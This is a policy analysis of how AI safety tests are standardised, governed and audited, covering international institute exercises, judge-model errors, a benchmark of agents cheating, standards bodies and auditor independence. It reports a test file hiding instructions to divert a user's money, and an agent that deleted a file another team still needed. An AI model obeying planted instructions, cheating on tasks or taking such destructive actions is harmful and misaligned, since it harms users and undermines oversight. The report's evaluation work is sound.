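Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and they run joint exercises to find out why their results differ. The institutes' network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and now focuses on the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

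According to NIST, the network's first exercise tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to study how differences in method affected the results. The second examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led this second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

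Seah and colleagues describe the third exercise, which tested agents and was the largest so far. In one part, led by Singapore, two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or reveal private information. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. All the tools were simulated. An agent failed if it did any of the harmful work or refused a harmless request.

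The larger agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. The institutes warned against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because they ran each combination of model and language only once. A difference of 2 percentage points corresponds to about three tasks.

Scoring was a bigger obstacle to comparison. Two other models, and then human annotators, judged every result. One judge model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15 to 36 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. The judge models were usually more lenient, though both were stricter in Mandarin. In one case, a judge model's output stated that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". With judges this unreliable, no number of trials could support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

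The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A standard could settle such cases in advance, but the answer depends partly on privacy law, which differs between countries.

An agent can also pass a test because it is incompetent. The smaller agent scored 8 percentage points higher at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected that the agent was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A standard can guard against this by requiring the agent to complete a similar harmless task first.

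The other part of the exercise, led by the United Kingdom, looked at the effect of test settings on two models' hacking ability. One setting, temperature, controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made one of the models less successful but hardly affected the other. The likely reason is that other settings already limited the second model to the likeliest next words. Two laboratories could therefore use the same temperature for two vendors' models and still not give them equivalent conditions. (The results section identifies the affected model as Model E, while the list of key findings names Model F.)

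Other settings mattered less. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the models could process hardly helped. A standard could perhaps leave these settings to the laboratory, although the institutes caution that more capable models may respond differently.

Faults in the test also affected the scores. On one of the two sets of exercises, an automated search found signs of a faulty test environment, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A more capable model might have worked round these faults, but a laboratory that repaired them would get a different score from one that didn't.

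### One test of 20 models

Differences between models can still be too large for such faults to explain. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results from testing 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

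| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain because 25 scenarios are a small sample. For Claude Opus 5.5, plausible rates range from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If a buyer set a limit of 5 per cent, the model would pass on its measured score but fail on the upper end of that range. A standard has to specify which figure the limit applies to.

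How the models rank also depends on which property is tested. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Faisal reports that they did well in Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions. A hospital worried about malicious documents and a software company worried about faked results might reasonably choose different models.

Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them and publishes the scores. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, and its 2 December changelog lists a new credit for Meta on the cheating benchmark. None of this shows that the scores are biased, but outsiders can't repeat the test because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private.

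### Attempts at a common method

Four efforts to standardise AI tests have each settled a different part of the problem.

Singapore's government introduced AI Verify in 2022 and made the software freely available the next year. It combines questions about a firm's processes with technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. The tests were designed for conventional models, such as one that scores loan applications. The foundation that maintains AI Verify also develops Moonshot, a testing platform for chatbots and agents, which Singapore used in the joint exercises. AI Verify produces a report but sets no pass mark, so two banks can complete it with very different results.

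The first version of AILuminate, released by the industry consortium MLCommons in December 2024, tested each chatbot with 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. A group of judge models scored the answers, and the chatbot received one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade required fewer than 0.1 per cent unsafe answers. The other grades depended on how the chatbot compared with small, openly available models, so its grade could change when MLCommons updated the comparison.

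AILuminate therefore fixes all five items in the first table, but its precision has limits. Its 12,000 prompts are enough to support a claim of 0.1 per cent overall, but each category has only about 1,000, so even a perfect result supports a claim of only 0.3 per cent for a single hazard. The judge models' errors add to the uncertainty. The first version also tested single answers, which are easier to score than an agent's long series of actions.

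ISO and IEC have focused on test methods. TS 4213, published in 2022, covers how to measure the performance of models that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. TS 42119-2 covers how to apply established software-testing practice to AI, and ISO and IEC have been developing further parts on deliberate attacks and on systems that generate text. These documents help laboratories use the same terms and statistics, but they contain no common set of test questions or pass mark for safety.

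In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated tests of language models. The draft covers how to choose a test that suits its purpose, run it and report the results. It is voluntary, and a laboratory could follow it with almost any harness. NIST's study of cheating shows how difficult scoring can be. People validated each successful case it reported, but NIST still warned that its software could have missed others.

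### Open tests and secret tests

If a tester publishes the questions, a developer can train its model on them, deliberately or because they appear in data collected from the internet. The model's score then improves, but its behaviour in other situations may not, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts to show developers the style of its AILuminate test, but kept the scored questions private.

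Secret tests are harder to challenge. The institutes found the wrong file name because they could read both the task and the agents' transcripts. A developer whose model failed the same task in a secret test would learn only that it had failed. OpenAI could object to the ARC-AGI-3 harness in July because it knew how the harness worked. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores from that harness and a second one.

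The US government has chosen to keep its own tests of advanced models secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' hacking abilities (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence and for protecting sensitive US networks, runs the tests. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can volunteer to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

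The government then negotiated the details with the companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reported that the White House was not releasing the framework.

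Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched security flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not necessarily the property being tested, the pass mark or the time limit.

De Mooy (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, noting that the government has long published the technical thresholds at which export controls apply to encryption and computer hardware while keeping its methods of assessment classified. She argues that it could do the same for AI, so that developers could predict before training ended whether their models would face a review. She also wants developers to receive written reasons and a right of appeal, and the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what resulted.

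One weakness of the comparison with encryption is that anyone can look up the length of an encryption key, but whether a model is "able to break into a defended network" depends on the harness, the settings and the judge, as scores in other tests do. To publish a meaningful threshold, the NSA would have to reveal something about its test conditions, and a developer might then train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that a simpler figure, such as the amount of computing used in training, would be only a screen, because later training can increase a model's abilities without taking it over the computing threshold.

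As long as the whole framework is secret, customers can't tell whether the government put two rival models through the same test. The agency could publish the definitions, the scoring rule and a few retired test items, and keep the current items secret. If a developer disputed a result, an official with security clearance who had not written the test could read the transcripts and look for mistakes such as a wrong file name.

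## Who writes the standard

An AI standard needs definitions, test conditions and a pass mark, and most of the people qualified to choose them work for the companies it will govern. A committee can follow every drafting rule, name no product and still produce a document that suits its most active members.

Committee members can also influence how others interpret a neutral text. In 1971 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code required a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, but named no manufacturer. A small company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay. An executive of its main rival, who was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code, helped draft a question to that subcommittee about time delays. The chairman's reply cast doubt on them, and the rival's sales staff used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982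 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

The cost of taking part favours large firms even when nobody misbehaves. Suppose three engineers, who each cost €150,000 a year, spend a quarter of their time on a standard. That costs €112,500 a year, which a large developer could easily afford. A consumer group with five staff would have to give up three quarters of one person's time to contribute the same hours.

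### Six safeguards and how they fail

*Circular No. A-119* favors private standards only if they come from bodies with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. Most formal standards bodies also invite public comment and ask participants to disclose patents.

| Safeguard | Purpose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Anyone affected can take part | One side recruits enough voters to win |
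| Balance of interests | No single interest dominates | A firm's consultants and customers count as separate interests but support the firm |
| Consensus | The committee has to deal with serious objections | A persistent objector delays the text or weakens it |
| Public comment | Outsiders can object before the text is final | Few outsiders have time to read it, and the committee can reject what they send |
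| Appeal | A higher body can correct an unfair decision | Appeals mostly concern procedure, so a weak threshold survives |
| Patent disclosure | Members know whose technology they are adopting | A participant keeps quiet about a patent application |

Open membership failed in 1980 at the US National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. An expert panel had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and it lost 394 to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that this did not make them immune from antitrust law.

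Votes at ISO and IEC are harder to pack because they belong to countries rather than companies, but a company can still try to influence the national committees. In 2007 Microsoft wanted its Office document format to become an international standard. More than 20 organisations, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before its vote. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, an offer Microsoft later called a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once.

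The format failed its first international ballot. It needed two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee and got 53 per cent. A revised text passed in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed over how ISO and IEC had handled the process, but both bodies rejected the appeals. The safeguards still had some effect, since the first vote forced Microsoft to accept many corrections.

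### Who sits on the European AI committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained to the European Ombudsman, counted the members of the CEN-CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), it reported that 55 per cent of the 143 members (about 79) came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent (about 13) from civil society. Almost a quarter of the company representatives worked for US firms.

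The count groups people by employer, so it measures presence rather than influence. A consultant may be advising a hospital or a large developer. Companies also disagree with one another. A small maker of CV-sorting software, for example, may want clear tests that a large rival would rather avoid. The national standards bodies, not the 143 individuals, cast the formal votes. The count is still good evidence of who is present when members settle the wording, usually long before a vote.

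The European Commission defends industry's role in writing the standards on the grounds that companies have expertise and use the standards. These are good reasons for companies to take part, but they don't justify companies outnumbering civil society six to one.

The EU has tried to correct the imbalance by helping to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in standards work. These organisations can comment but have no vote in the formal ballots. The EU also amended its law in 2022 so that only the national standards bodies of EU and associated countries can take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The amendment was partly a response to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies from outside Europe vote directly. It limits foreign companies' formal power, but their European subsidiaries can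 still join national committees.

### Speed, openness and independence

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. Each existing way of setting standards involves a trade-off.

| Route | Speed | Who can take part | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Often about three years | Experts chosen by national bodies | Countries vote, but company staff do much of the drafting |
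| CEN-CENELEC | 38 months from the Commission's request to the first AI Act standard | Experts chosen by national bodies, and some funded public-interest groups | As above, with a review by the Commission |
| NIST | Months for a draft | Anyone can comment | Government staff write the text, under political direction |
| Industry consortium | As fast as its members agree | Whoever the members admit | Low |

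NIST has tried to combine its own speed with the legitimacy of a formal standards body. In a pilot project announced in 2025, it collects public suggestions, writes a "zero draft" and offers it to a private standards body. That body puts the text through its usual process and can change it. The first topics included how to document models and datasets, and how to test AI systems.

A zero draft lets people who can't commit to years of meetings comment at the beginning without joining a committee. The draft also influences the final standard, since a committee tends to edit the text it is given instead of starting again. But the companies on the committee can still remove whatever they dislike, and a small group that commented on the zero draft may not be there to object.

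In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its unit for advanced AI, started an initiative on standards for agents. The initiative supports industry-led standards and openly developed protocols that let agents work with one another's software. It also includes research on security and on how agents prove their identity. For the payment agent, an identity standard could let a bank verify which company authorised a payment, whichever developer trained the model. The initiative is a programme for producing standards, so a bank can't yet claim conformity with it.

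NIST doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but it does depend on the administration, as the White House showed when it directed NIST to remove topics from its risk framework.

Consortia avoid most of these delays because their members set their own procedures. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop evaluations and a "public library of solutions" to support standards (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). The Forum, which describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, has a mandate to "support standards development", one of three, and has published a technical report on how developers test models for dangerous capabilities.

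The Forum has the right experts for this, but it admits only firms that develop and deploy frontier models, so a hospital that uses those models cannot join and vote for a stricter test. Another consortium, the Open Secure AI Alliance, issued guidelines called SAFE in August 2026. A consortium's guidelines do not bind outsiders by themselves, but a large customer can make them requirements by citing them in its contracts, even if nobody outside the consortium had a say in the text.

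### Proposals for a frontier standards body

In 2026 the leading developers began asking for a dedicated body. The US government had been improvising. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and no published standard specified what either company had to do.

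Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, favour a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google published its proposal in June, and Hassabis published an essay setting out his in July. The body he proposed would test the most powerful models before release. He wanted industry to provide most of its funding so that the body could afford "world-class technical talent" and computing power, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

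The idea had support within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report that Thomas cites.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency with the power to block releases. OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen CAISI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would also write recent state laws, including California's SB 53, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wants an international forum. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, he called for national and international standards.

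These plans differ in who makes the final decision. Amodei's plan would let officials stop a release directly. Under the FINRA model, a private body would normally act first, and officials could overrule it. An international forum could agree on a threshold, but national governments would probably have to enforce it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants officials to write the standards too. Under ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, the regulator would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower a standard it had set. The ban on lowering standards would stop companies from lobbying for weaker ones, but it could lock in a test that was later found to measure the wrong thing. The government could act in an emergency before a standard existed, subject to quick court review. The plan would expire after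 nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### What FINRA's authority rests on

FINRA is private, but its power comes from Congress. The law requires nearly every US brokerage firm to join, and a firm that FINRA expels generally can't stay in business. According to Thomas (2026), *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, which comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

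A major FINRA rule goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, but the SEC can reverse it within 60 days. An AI standards body could use the same two tracks. A new type of safety test would need approval in advance, while a corrected file name in an existing test could take effect immediately.

FINRA can examine its members' records and can fine, suspend or permanently bar members. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Twelve of the governors on FINRA's board represent the public and ten represent the industry. The SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete from them.

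Its record is mixed. In 1994 economists reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many shares at odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap instead of $125. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them but was slow to do so. The SEC stepped in, and Thomas notes that it required a more varied governing board, including seats for the public.

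Bernard Madoff, who ran one of history's largest investment frauds, also owned a brokerage firm that FINRA and its predecessor examined. Neither found the fraud before it collapsed in 2008. The SEC, a public supervisor, also missed it despite detailed warnings over many years, so public supervision doesn't guarantee that fraud will be caught. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers afterwards.

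The Nasdaq case is the more worrying precedent for AI. Thomas argues that members of a self-regulator want it to scrutinise their rivals, because each rule burdens some firms more than others. This works when a lapse gives one firm an advantage, as when a single developer skips a costly test, but fails when every member gains from the same lapse. If weakening a test would save all the frontier developers months, none of them has a reason to complain.

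AI also has fewer firms than finance. An AI body might have a dozen members, as Thomas acknowledges, and each would have far more influence than a typical broker. A small membership makes it easier for a supervisor to watch every firm, but also easier for the firms to agree among themselves.

### A plan without a supervisor

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a safety standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to proceed with the body without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier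 AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal supervision. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Li Jia (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

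The Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself. According to Li, some of them thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

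The companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had apparently not done so by early December. The signatories' minimum internal standards under the White House accord are due on 31 January, and if the Authority isn't ready by then, each company can write its own.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all US brokerage firms | Undecided |
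| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and permanent bars | None announced |
| Appeal outside the body | The SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
| Leadership | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Candidates under discussion |

Without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked a rule could leave the Standards Authority. Suppose the Authority required two months of outside testing before each release. A developer that left could reach the market two months ahead of the members, who would then press for a shorter test. Thomas's main argument for compulsory membership is that it removes this advantage. He gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

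Without a supervisor, a self-regulator also has one less reason to keep improving its rules. Thomas expects that a self-regulator under no pressure will write one acceptable set of rules and stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, which would give developers a reason to produce a good rule first.

A third loss is legal protection. Because Congress put FINRA's structure into law, rival brokers can agree on rules of conduct through it without breaking antitrust law. Three AI companies can lawfully agree on a standard without such a law, but a developer shut out by one of the standard's requirements could sue them, as a maker of plastic conduit sued the steel companies.

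Independent leaders could make up for part of this. According to Li, the candidates for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Some had not yet been approached. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well but have connections that would need managing. METR assesses OpenAI's models, for example, so Barnes could be advising on the rules for certifying her own organisation. Any AI standards body, public or private, faces a shortage of experts without such connections.

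### Could anyone else write workable rules?

The argument for letting developers write the rules is that they know things an outside committee may not, such as how a company trains its models, which tests it has tried, and why a test gives misleading results. Some of this knowledge is secret, and some exists only in the experience of the people who do the work. For example, when OpenAI complained about the ARC-AGI-3 harness, its engineers knew which settings had held down their model's scores.

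Governments also struggle to hire such people. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and argues that Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. An industry-funded self-regulator could pay that salary. Developers could also lend staff to its technical committees, which would keep the rules up to date but put the companies' employees back in charge of drafting.

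The same knowledge lets developers choose rules that suit them. A company that already reviews 5 per cent of its agents' sessions might propose a minimum of 5 per cent, and outsiders might not know that it could afford to review 50 per cent. Developers could also prefer requirements about process to ones about results. Thomas himself suggests process requirements for an AI self-regulator because they are easier to verify, but a firm can satisfy them while accepting a high level of risk, as with Alder and Birch.

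Rules can also be too costly for rivals. If required tests cost $5 million per model, they add 0.25 per cent to the cost of a model that took $2 billion to develop, but 10 per cent to the cost of one that took $50 million. The tests may be justified if both models could help someone build a weapon, but if only the larger one could, the rule mostly protects the larger company from competition.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, questions who drafts the rules, who may take part and which companies benefit. Some people close to the Standards Authority had similar worries about developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Li, the founders did not expect to assess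 Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, but the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine who is assessed later. Those developers could therefore come under rules they had no part in writing.

Thomas considers this risk small for frontier models, since they already cost billions of dollars to train and compliance would add little. That is plausible as long as the rules cover only such models. He proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California uses, and would have the government supervisor control it because existing members have an interest in where it is set. But his plan gives some of the firms it governs no vote. Foreign developers would have to comply without seats on the board, and companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the supervisor without joining the self-regulator.

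The best protection in his design is the way the board is chosen. In April he proposed a seat for each member company. By July he preferred to have all members elect the industry governors, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. A new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independent ones. This would keep out a candidate only the companies wanted, but it would also let the companies reject anyone they considered too strict.

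Thomas would reduce developers' influence over the budget by charging the firms that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Developers would then not directly pay the body that judges their models, although some of the firms charged, including Google and Microsoft, also develop models.

Thomas admits that a government agency could in theory have the same advantages if Congress gave it industry funding, market salaries and faster procedures, but he doubts that Congress would. He also argues that a private board could be more independent of politics, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. But the agency he proposes to supervise the board would be in the Commerce Department, and could be as political as any other.

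All of this needs legislation. Thomas suggests that, as a first step, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt such agreements from antitrust liability. The developers would write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. The three companies could submit the Standards Authority's rules to CAISI in the same way. A developer with few government customers would lose little by ignoring the rules.

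## Who checks conformity, and who pays for the check

Most people who depend on a safety standard can't check whether a company has met it. They rely on an auditor, whom the company has usually chosen and paid. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors, according to Stan. Apparently they will also choose and pay the auditors themselves. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client, but outsiders may never notice if the auditor reports too few.

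### The chain behind a certificate

One remedy is to audit the auditors. Schellman, the firm whose chief executive wants stricter rules for the White House audits, issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US accreditor, had confirmed that Schellman was competent and impartial enough to issue it. Accreditors from other countries examine ANAB in turn.

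| Party | Whom it judges | Who pays its fees |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman, the certifier | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| ANAB, the accreditor | Schellman | Schellman and the other bodies it accredits |
| Global Accreditation Cooperation, an association of accreditors that began work in 2026 | ANAB | ANAB and the other members |

Accreditors that pass this review by their peers agree to recognise one another's accreditations, so that a hospital in Japan can rely on an American certificate without investigating the American certifier.

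The chain reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because everyone in the table is paid by the party they judge. EU law limits this risk by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which may not seek profit or compete with other countries' bodies. Several accreditors compete in the United States, so a certifier that finds one too strict can apply to another.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO and IEC published it in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under that standard, a certifier may not advise a client on the system it certifies. The certifier reviews the client's documents, checks whether staff follow them, returns at least once a year, and repeats the full audit every three years. ISO/IEC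 42006 adds that the audit team must understand AI technology and its risks, and that the certifier must allow enough time for the client's size and the complexity of its AI systems.

The resulting certificate covers how the client manages AI, not the client's models, so the general rules forbid clients from putting the certifier's mark on a product.

Accreditors can therefore already vouch for people who certify the management of AI, but not yet for people who judge whether a frontier model is safe. That would require an agreed description of a competent audit, and Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no such standard existed.

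### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that might pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

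- A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they chose numbers that would pass.

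Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it didn't. The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between factories), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

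The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the central pool alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal. If an auditor files 20 false readings and each has a 1 in 10 chance of a repeat measurement, the chance that the engineers repeat at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A regulator can therefore deter habitual cheating without repeating most of the work.

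Two conditions that helped in Gujarat may be missing for AI regulators. First, anyone with the right instrument can repeat a measurement of the dust in a chimney, whereas two testers may disagree about whether an agent cheated. Second, the factories had a reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could penalise them or shut them down, a power no one has over the companies in the White House accord.

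### Breast implants and the limits of a certifier's duty

An auditor can also fail because the client deceives it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. From 1997 the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, certified PIP's quality system. The AI Act requires the same kind of organisation for some biometric systems.

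TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have noticed the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

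National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 but held in 2020, in another patient's case, that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to many of the women who had sued.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has since changed this duty by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. The interval is long, but manufacturers can no longer be sure of having time to hide the evidence.

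The Gujarat reforms might not have exposed PIP, because an honest auditor paid from a central pool would have seen the same tidy factory. To expose PIP, TÜV Rheinland would have needed surprise visits, purchase records and samples from the production line. An AI standard would have the same weakness if it required independent payment but let the company choose what the auditor saw.

### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

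*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits partly by how well they would withstand this kind of deception.

| Level | What the auditor does | How much confidence it gives | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system, reading selected documents and interviewing key staff | Finds glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
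| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff in several departments | Finds negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined, but not determined concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Works with the company for years, monitors it continuously and may examine any system or decision | Finds most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
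| AAL-4, very high | Adds several independent teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Holds even if a company with large resources tries to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

TÜV Rheinland's announced visits belonged near the bottom of this scale because the inspectors took much of what PIP showed them on trust. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are rough guesses.

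A level describes the audit, not the company. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so "AAL-3" in an advertisement would mean little without the auditor's conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. A company could therefore meet the White House's December deadline with an AAL-1 audit, from which the public would learn little about the company as a whole.

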